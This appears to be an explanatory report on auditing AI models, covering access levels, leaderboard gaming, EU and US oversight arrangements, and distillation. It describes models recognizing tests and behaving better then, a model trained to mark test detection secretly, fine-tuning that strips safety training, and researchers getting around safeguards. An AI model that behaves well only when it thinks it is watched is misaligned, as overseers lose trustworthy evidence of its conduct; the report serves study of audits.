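*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors are much better at finding inputs that produce harmful answers when they have white-box access. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then follow the most promising changes, whereas an auditor with only the API has to try changes and see what happens.

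Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this kind of calculation. Researchers didn't have those models' weights, so they worked out the attacks on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. That is good evidence that white-box methods find failures other methods miss, and it means outsiders can get some of the benefit without a closed model's weights. The advantage of white-box methods is clearest for image models, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but point out that the two kinds find different failures. Black-box searches mostly produce readable prompts, while white-box ones often produce apparent nonsense that no human tester would think of.

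Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's safety training normally suppresses. In several studies, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid most of a language model's safety training. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, an auditor who can fine-tune it can find out whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse. The difference matters if the weights might leak or the provider sells fine-tuning.

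Access to a model's internal values might even provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Through the API, an auditor can only compare the model's answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal, and hope to have asked enough questions. With access to the internal values, the auditor could test whether they differ between the two groups. If no classifier could tell the groups apart using those values, the model would be much less likely to treat them differently.

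Auditors also benefit from what the developer knows. After an early audit by the testing organization METR, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behavior if it had known more about METR's approach. Getting a model to perform at its limit takes skill, and most of the people with that skill work for developers. But an auditor who relies on the developer's staff is less independent.

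To answer objections about security, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. There is a precedent for on-site inspection, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also note that developers routinely hire researchers from one another, so an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may be no greater risk than an employee. These arguments are persuasive for on-site inspections. The interface is less certain, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some of the model's internal values, and Casper and colleagues describe its design as an open problem.

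Their answers on cost and the quality of the tools are weaker. Large models require expensive hardware and rare expertise, and looking for faults earns little money. They also concede that nobody could yet explain in detail how a leading model works. An auditor with complete access but poor tools could still miss a fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but says that it carries less risk than deeper access, works for any kind of model, and produces evidence about the actual system. Gender Shades had all of these advantages. The paper also says that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer and the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

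### Providers that recognize the auditor

A provider that knows which account belongs to an auditor can give that account a better model, stricter filters or more careful instructions. It could do this without bad intent, for example by setting each account's filters according to how much it trusts that account.

An auditor can ask the provider to explain its decisions, but the provider can lie. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin color but blames their shoes. They prove that a single explanation is never enough to expose such a lie.

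Suppose a bank illegally refuses a loan to a 62-year-old because of her age, then looks for a lawful rule that would also have disqualified her. She has €4,000 in savings, so the bank tells her that it requires €5,000. She can check that her savings are below €5,000 and that the bank refused her, and both facts fit the explanation. The bank can always find such a rule because, if necessary, it could use one that disqualifies only people with exactly her savings, income and job.

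She could expose the lie by finding a 49-year-old with the same savings, income and job who got the loan. Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard such pairs are to find, using 30 small neural networks trained on the records of 1,000 bank clients. They swapped four features that a bank might want to hide, such as age and foreign status, between real clients. Swapping all four changed the decision in an average of 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

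They calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. These numbers are higher than the 106 or so and 1,700 or so that the average rates alone would give, because the networks varied a lot and those that rarely used the forbidden features were harder to detect. A provider could also block an account that sent so many similar requests.

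A summary of a language model's reasoning is an explanation of the same kind. If the summary gives a late parcel as the reason the shop's model filed a complaint under "delivery", the shop can check whether the parcel was late but not whether that was why the model chose the category. The shop can also change one detail of the complaint at a time and see whether the category changes, as the tester does with the bank.

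Such pairs help only if the provider answers the tester as it answers everyone else. If the bank recognized the tester and switched to a fair model, no number of pairs would reveal how its usual model behaves. The auditor's best defense is to buy access through ordinary accounts as well, and to use the tests for a substituted model to compare the answers from the two kinds of account. If an audit uses only an account that the provider set up for it, the results apply only to that account.

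### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently in a test even if its provider has done nothing to cause this. Test questions tend to be tidier than real ones, and invented emergencies often contain details that are too convenient. If a model detects these signs and behaves better as a result, the audit will make it look safer than it is.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured in *EvalDetectBench* how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC (0.5 would be guessing) ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Developers have since released newer models, which are probably better at this.

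Part of this may come from differences between the sources, much as dates revealed the answers in tests of training data. Every judge rated conversations written by one Claude model as more lifelike than the rest. Li and colleagues attribute 11% of the variation in the scores for real conversations to which model wrote the replies. They propose a partial correction, but the AUCs above don't include it.

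A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The usual way to check is to search its reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Results from UK AISI suggest that this is becoming less reliable. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite its figures for two successive models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
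|---|---|---|
| Recognized the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Searching only for remarks would have made the newer model seem much less aware of tests, although it recognized them almost four times as often when asked. The question itself may have suggested the answer, so the 45.5% doesn't show how often the model had recognized a test during the task. Outside auditors can't even search for remarks properly, because providers hide the full reasoning.

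Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes their conflicting results. One team added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found little effect on the models' answers. Another found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in one safety test. A third found that models took fewer secret actions against their instructions when they reasoned about being tested. The effect probably depends on the situation. A model that suspects a test has little reason to change its answer to a school mathematics problem, but it may have reason to change its decision about whether to deceive its employer.

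Anthropic has the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could investigate directly whether the model behaved better when it recognized a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Some of its good behavior in the original tests therefore seems to have depended on recognizing that they were tests, which nobody could have established through the API.

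Test awareness also weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model recognizes 45.5% of an auditor's 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,635 provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, so the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result rises from 0.1% to 0.18%. If it recognizes 90%, the limit rises to 1%. The auditor doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognizes, so can't calculate the actual limit.

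White-box access doesn't yet solve this either. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the sign § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The researchers could then see from the sign what the model had concluded. They tried to infer this conclusion from the model's internal values with three families of methods, including ten detectors of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend for finding out what a model knows. None of the methods worked reliably.

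This supports the objection that the tools are immature, at least for this purpose, but the experiment mostly concerns exam questions. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 14.8% of its answers to prompts from real conversations, and 5.0% of its answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore learned less about the safety tests that auditors worry about most.

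### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Many customers rely on public rankings instead of commissioning an audit. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a win over a strong model raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

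Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published only the score of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

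Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the two scores for the same model were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest of several scores benefits from that error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of ten about 15.

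Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their paper gives two different figures. A summary reports about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text reports about 50 from 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that the gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena's figure is more plausible for gains from luck alone. A developer can gain more if the versions differ in quality, but then it has also found a better model, and customers benefit if it sells that one.

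The model customers can buy isn't always the one that was ranked. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on a popular AI leaderboard, which puzzled users who tried the model and didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* mentions a report that Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". If so, a customer comparing models by rank would have relied on the score of a model that wasn't for sale.

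Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that developers tested privately keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on Arena. Developers may still test several versions and see the results privately. They may also choose a system prompt for the leaderboard, so a customer who calls the same model without that prompt may get different answers.

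### Repeating a study after the model is gone

Old models also disappear from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of all retired models. Votes still allow an indirect comparison between an old model and a new one through models that faced both, but this comparison gets weaker as old models drop out, especially because visitors' prompts change over time.

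The same problem is worse in research on commercial models. A second team that wants to check a surprising result needs the same model, but the provider may have withdrawn it or pointed its name at a newer one. A different result could then mean that the first team made a mistake or that the model changed. Arena requires developers to keep a new model's API open for only 30 days after launch, far less time than most studies take from first test to publication.

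Researchers can make their results easier to verify by naming the dated snapshot they tested and publishing every prompt and answer, along with the settings, host and time of each request. Others can then check the scoring or score the same answers differently. Researchers should also publish the tests that found no failures, because readers need to know whether ten failures came from 100 prompts or 100,000.

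However, saved answers can't show how a model would have responded to new inputs. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that facial features or ways of presenting gender might explain some of the errors. To separate these from skin color, another team would have needed new photographs and access to the spring 2017 versions of the services, which the companies replaced within months of the audit.

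## Deeper access for auditors and the rules that provide it

Developers could offer auditors several kinds of access that go beyond an ordinary customer account but stop short of a copy of the weights. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access outside researchers need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing this and other work, concludes that commercial APIs are too shallow and inflexible for many kinds of research and evaluation. Developers hesitate to offer deeper access because they fear it would help people steal or misuse their models.

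### From a research account to the weights

| Access | What an auditor could find out | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Research account that the provider won't close over hostile tests | How the model responds to thousands of requests that break the usage rules | An attacker may pose as a researcher |
| Version without safety filters | Whether the model refuses by itself or depends on the filter | Harmful answers reach the tester |
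| Log-probabilities | How close the model came to giving another answer | Faster copying and clues to the model's size |
| Base model and older versions | What later training changed | Fewer refusals, and the cost of keeping more models running |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a refusal hides an ability | A version of the model without its safety training |
| Internal values | Whether the model has recognized a test | Leaks of some of the weights |
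| Supervised work on the developer's premises | How the developer trained, tested and monitored the model | Auditors learn trade secrets |
| A copy of the weights | Anything the auditor's tools can measure | A theft that nobody can undo |

Removing the filters lets an auditor test the model and its safeguards separately. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in reply to 2% of an auditor's requests, and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. In 3,000 tests through the public API, the auditor would see about three failures. Without the filter, there would be about 60. Customers today face the lower failure rate, but they would face the higher one if the filter broke down or somebody learned to evade it. An auditor needs both results, because a report based only on the unfiltered version would exaggerate the danger to customers.

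Auditors can use log-probabilities to find failures too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request every time the auditor tries it, but gives "Sure" a 0.01% probability as the first token. With text alone, the auditor would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that token at least once. With log-probabilities, a single value of −9.2 would be enough to detect it. The API would have to return the log-probability of a token the auditor chose, since one this unlikely may not be among the 20 that OpenAI's API can list. The auditor would also have to see how the reply continued, because an answer that starts with "Sure" can still end in a refusal.

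A base model is a model that its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a developer can offer the base model through an API without releasing the weights. The paper also asks for access to older versions and to families of related models, which help researchers study how abilities grow with size and predict what the next model will be able to do. Older versions are probably the easiest to provide, since the developer has already sold them to the public.

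Fine-tuning is more dangerous because a model that an auditor has trained to stop refusing will explain how to make a poison to anyone with access to it. The developer can keep the tuned model on its own servers, restrict it to named people and delete it afterwards. But the auditor then depends on the developer's training method, which may be too weak to bring out an ability that the model has.

Auditors working under supervision at the developer's offices can examine evidence that no API returns, such as training data and records of past incidents. But this takes up staff time, and after the auditors leave, they still remember what they saw.

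Besides the right kind of access, an auditor needs information about the model and enough time to evaluate it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats these as separate questions. Time can be the tightest limit. Two reviewers who each judge 30 answers an hour get through 2,400 in a 40-hour week. If they find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 800, however good their access was.

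### When a test breaks the terms of service

An outsider who has no agreement with the developer is bound by the same terms of service as any customer, and good tests often violate those terms. A university team that wants to know whether a model will help with fraud has to ask for that help many times and in many ways, as a fraudster would. The provider may close the team's account halfway through the study. It could also sue for breach of contract, or argue that the team broke an anti-hacking law by getting around a safeguard.

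The researchers who recovered nearly whole novels from commercial models had to get around safeguards on two of the models. Other researchers ask permission first. The team that measured the hidden dimensions of OpenAI's models had the company's permission, but withheld two results at its request. Asking is safer for testers, but it tells the company what to expect and lets it refuse permission or influence what the public hears.

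Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its faults. Companies would voluntarily make two commitments:

| | Legal safe harbor | Technical safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promises | Not to take legal action over the research | Not to close the researcher's account for it |
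| Who qualifies | People doing research in good faith and in the public interest, who follow the established rules for reporting security flaws | The same people |

The most important condition concerns who decides what counts as good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection, but they left that decision to their own "sole discretion". A researcher whose results embarrassed a company would therefore have to rely on that same company to judge their good faith fairly.

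Criminals would also call themselves researchers, so a company has good reason not to protect every account that claims to be doing research. It could instead let universities or another independent body vouch for people in advance, or let researchers appeal to someone outside the company after a ban. However a safe harbor is worded, the developer's promise doesn't bind resellers, copyright owners or public prosecutors, and it gives researchers no more access than other customers have.

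A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports about a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing matters because attacks developed on one model often succeed against others, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave its competitors' customers exposed.

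### What governments and auditors can demand

Three arrangements from 2026 promise outside scrutiny of the largest developers' models, but only the European one is legally binding.

| | AI Act, Article 92 | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The European Commission and experts it appoints | An auditor hired by each company | "Qualified independent evaluators" |
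| To what | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to the weights | Not specified; the auditor assesses the company's controls | Not specified |
| Is it binding? | Yes, with fines | No | No |
| Timing | In force since August 2, 2026 | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | No deadline |

The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model to check whether the provider obeys the law, if the provider's documents don't settle the question. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. Before requesting access, the AI Office may talk to the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fine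 for refusing.

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, go much further. They list the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so a provider can't satisfy a request with an interface too slow to use.

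These powers address weaknesses of audits through an API. A provider can give a known auditor a better model than its customers get, but an evaluator with access to the hosting servers could check which weights the customers' requests reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, so the provider can't study the questions and prepare for the next round. An evaluator who can change the system's state could try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

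The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people best able to test these models have recently worked with a developer, so a strict reading of these criteria could exclude much of the field. The provider can object to an expert who doesn't meet the legal criteria.

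Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Starting with documents follows the order that Article 92 implies for questions of compliance, where the Office conducts an evaluation only if the documents prove insufficient.

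Article 92 gives no access to a university, a journalist or the shop with its complaint sorter. A company that builds its own AI system on a model can file a complaint, but the Commission decides whether to act on it. The Commission must also keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn that a model failed an evaluation without learning how.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even with full access, the AI Office has to rely partly on developers' own ideas of what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies could run the same 3,000 tests, find three failures each and reach opposite conclusions because one had decided beforehand that three was acceptable. The paper proposes a public classification of such decisions that would make them visible without dictating them. This would make safety claims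 easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluation under Article 92 examines a model for a particular purpose and then ends. The AI Office is also looking into embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work with a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, much as employees do. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, invites proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

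This access includes models that the developer uses only internally, records of incidents, and advance notice of new training methods. Customers can learn almost nothing about any of these through an API. Outsiders usually add to a process that the developer runs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how the industry body's member companies work, internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outside assessors can support both stages "where appropriate". An embedded evaluator could notice something that nobody had thought to ask about, whereas one who works this way mostly answers the developer's questions.

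Evaluators who spend months in a developer's office may start to see things as the developer does. The AI Office's list of topics therefore includes rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take certain jobs. It also covers what evaluators may publish, how long a developer may delay publication, and whether a report should say if the missing parts affect its conclusions. These decisions will matter to outside readers, who can learn little from a finding of "no serious faults" unless the report also lists the systems that the developer refused to show.

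The AI Office also wants to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a plan to experts from 19 organizations in July, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts responded well but had concerns. Evaluators are supposed to be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Financial independence is the hardest to arrange if the provider pays for the evaluation.

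### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company chooses its own auditor. Six companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
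2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The auditor therefore examines the company's controls. That could include testing the models, but an auditor could do much of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires publishing them.

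The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

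A company could thus keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. The timing is also awkward, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they could use to assess the controls. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, and companies that already have auditors would find such a law easier to accept.

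Companies and governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few chosen evaluators test its models could sign without changing its practices.

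The list of signatories has changed since the signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies and invited others to join. The Dutch government's version, from the next day, lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want quick results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

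| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft, Mistral | Not signed | Signed |

The signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public collection of them, which could include test methods. This may be the Call's most useful promise for people outside the companies, because a university team could then rerun some of the tests through an ordinary account and compare the results.

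The declaration promises reporting lines that protect researchers inside the companies, and governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Neither measure would stop a provider from closing an outside researcher's account, so the declaration does little for testers who fear a ban.

### Scoring what companies disclose

People without special access can still compare how much each company chooses to reveal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on this out of 100. For the first edition, in October 2023, its team defined 100 indicators, including some about the data, labor and computing power behind a model. The team searched public information on ten companies, scored them, and let them dispute the scores before publication. For the second edition, in May 2024, 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, and some revealed information they had never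 published.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which had new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

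A high score shows that a company has answered many questions, but not that its answers are true. A developer that published a false figure for its training compute would earn the same credit as one that published the real figure. Telling them apart would require seeing the training records, which the AI Office can demand but the people who compile the index can't.

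## Copying a model by training on its answers

A rival company can reproduce much of what a model does without its weights or training records. It can buy access like any other customer, collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models. In 2026, American companies and government agencies accused several Chinese developers of using it to copy American models.

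### From questions to a trained student

The model that gives the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Suppose a company wants a small model that can fix software bugs. It chooses the tasks, perhaps 10,000 bug reports from public projects. It sends each report to the teacher four times and gets 40,000 proposed fixes. Then it runs each project's tests on the fixes and throws away the ones that fail. If 70% pass, 28,000 fixes remain, and the company trains the student on those.

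Because the student model is trained only on the teacher's correct answers, it could become more reliable than the teacher on tasks with an automatic test. Essays and business advice have no such test, so the company needs people or another model to judge those answers.

The training uses the same loss as fine-tuning, with the teacher's answer as the desired reply. If the API returned the teacher's probability *q*ᵢ for every possible next token, the company could compare those with the student's probabilities *p*ᵢ at each position instead:

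loss = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training pushes the student's logit for each token in proportion to *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. With text alone, *q*ᵢ is 1 for the token that the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others. Here is the parcel example again, with a student that starts out knowing little about delivery days:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
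|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Push from the teacher's probabilities | +26.5 | −15.5 | −11.0 |
| Push from the single answer "Monday" | +60 | −40 | −20 |
| Push from the single answer "Friday" | −40 | −40 | +80 |

The answer "Friday" pushes the student in the wrong direction, but it comes up only 9% of the time. Over many answers, the pushes average out to those in the third row. Withholding probabilities therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

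A teacher model can also help a student without being imitated. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to invent practice tasks, clean training data and grade another model's attempts. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks and training rewards its successful attempts. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a program still works after being translated into another programming language takes a very capable grader.

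### What the student doesn't get

Distillation copies none of the teacher's weights, whereas the 2024 attack on OpenAI's probabilities recovered part of a real model. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design. It learns to do the chosen tasks roughly as the teacher does, and its success depends partly on how many answers and how much computing power are available for training. A small student can't store all the facts that a large teacher stores.

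A student model often lacks its teacher's safeguards. A training set of 28,000 bug fixes contains no examples of the teacher refusing a request, and the filters that screen requests run on the provider's servers, separately from the model, so copying the model's answers doesn't copy them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that such a student can have strong coding abilities while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training.

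A distilled model isn't necessarily dangerous, because its developer can add its own safeguards. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) complains that companies have released such models without safeguards to match their abilities. Anthropic also reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the answers it was trained on contained little about either, because general reasoning carries over between subjects.

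### Permitted and forbidden uses

Many kinds of distillation are allowed. The image company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI has sold tools that let business customers train smaller models on the answers of larger ones. Developers of open models often let anyone do this with their models.

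Most disputes concern customers who use a closed model to build a competitor. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI rules that took effect on November 20. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or their output to build a replacement for those models, whether by producing training data, grading answers or selecting data. The ban also covers people who do this for someone else without training a model themselves.

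The shop with the complaint sorter should read such terms closely. If it had a closed model label 10,000 complaints and trained its own small model on the labels, the small model would replace the closed one for that job. The description would then arguably fit the shop, even though it isn't the sort of competitor OpenAI is worried about.

OpenAI and CNAS also define improper distillation differently. OpenAI includes any systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help improve another. CNAS includes only copying at scale for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that broke the same terms of service in the same way as one of those companies would therefore fit OpenAI's definition but not the one behind CNAS's policy proposals.

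Copying a model's answers may break a contract without legally being theft. According to the legal research group LawAI, it is hard to claim trade secret protection for answers that anyone with an account can get. The case would be different if the copier had obtained the model's full hidden reasoning, as Anthropic and OpenAI now allege. CNAS adds that using false or stolen credentials is likely a crime in the United States, regardless of how the answers are later used.

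### How much the hidden reasoning adds

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tested what the reasoning traces they hide are worth to a copier.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported results for student models trained on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries instead scored 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*).

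The test has 500 problems, so the gap is 43 problems. If the two models were equally good, the choice of problems would produce a gap that large by chance less than once in 500 comparisons, though luck in training could add to it. The scores now mean little on their own. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. That should affect the gap less, as long as both students started from the same model.

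OpenAI published a similar comparison in November. It collected reasoning traces from a model of Astra's class that was working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one copy of a student model on the full traces and another on the summaries that customers can see, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores on two security tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers.

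| Test | Reinforcement learning | Limit on reasoning | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | About 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

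The student trained on the full traces did better on both tests when it had plenty of tokens to reason with, but worse on ExploitBench when it had few. It may have learned to reason at length, as its teacher does, and run out of tokens before it finished. Full traces are therefore most useful to a copier who can let the student write long answers.

凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of the same experiment, highlights OpenAI's conclusion that traces of purely defensive work can teach a student skills that are also useful for attacks. The ExploitBench scores fit that conclusion. But the student given only summaries still reached 26.2%, so hiding the traces would have lowered a copier's score by only about ten points.

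Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the full traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29.1 points, while the gap between the two students afterwards was 7.8 points. Javaheri and colleagues found that a copier can do as well without the full traces after such training, and they point out that tests of defenses usually stop right after distillation. In OpenAI's test the gap remained after reinforcement learning, but the students had only a little of it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

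Anthropic and OpenAI both annoy customers by hiding traces, so both benefit from results that justify doing so. Outsiders can't repeat either experiment without the hidden traces, but they could run the same comparison with an open teacher such as DeepSeek-R1, whose full reasoning anyone can read. To measure how much the student gained from the teacher, they would also have to test a student trained on neither traces nor summaries.

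### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Anthropic's published grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |
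| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
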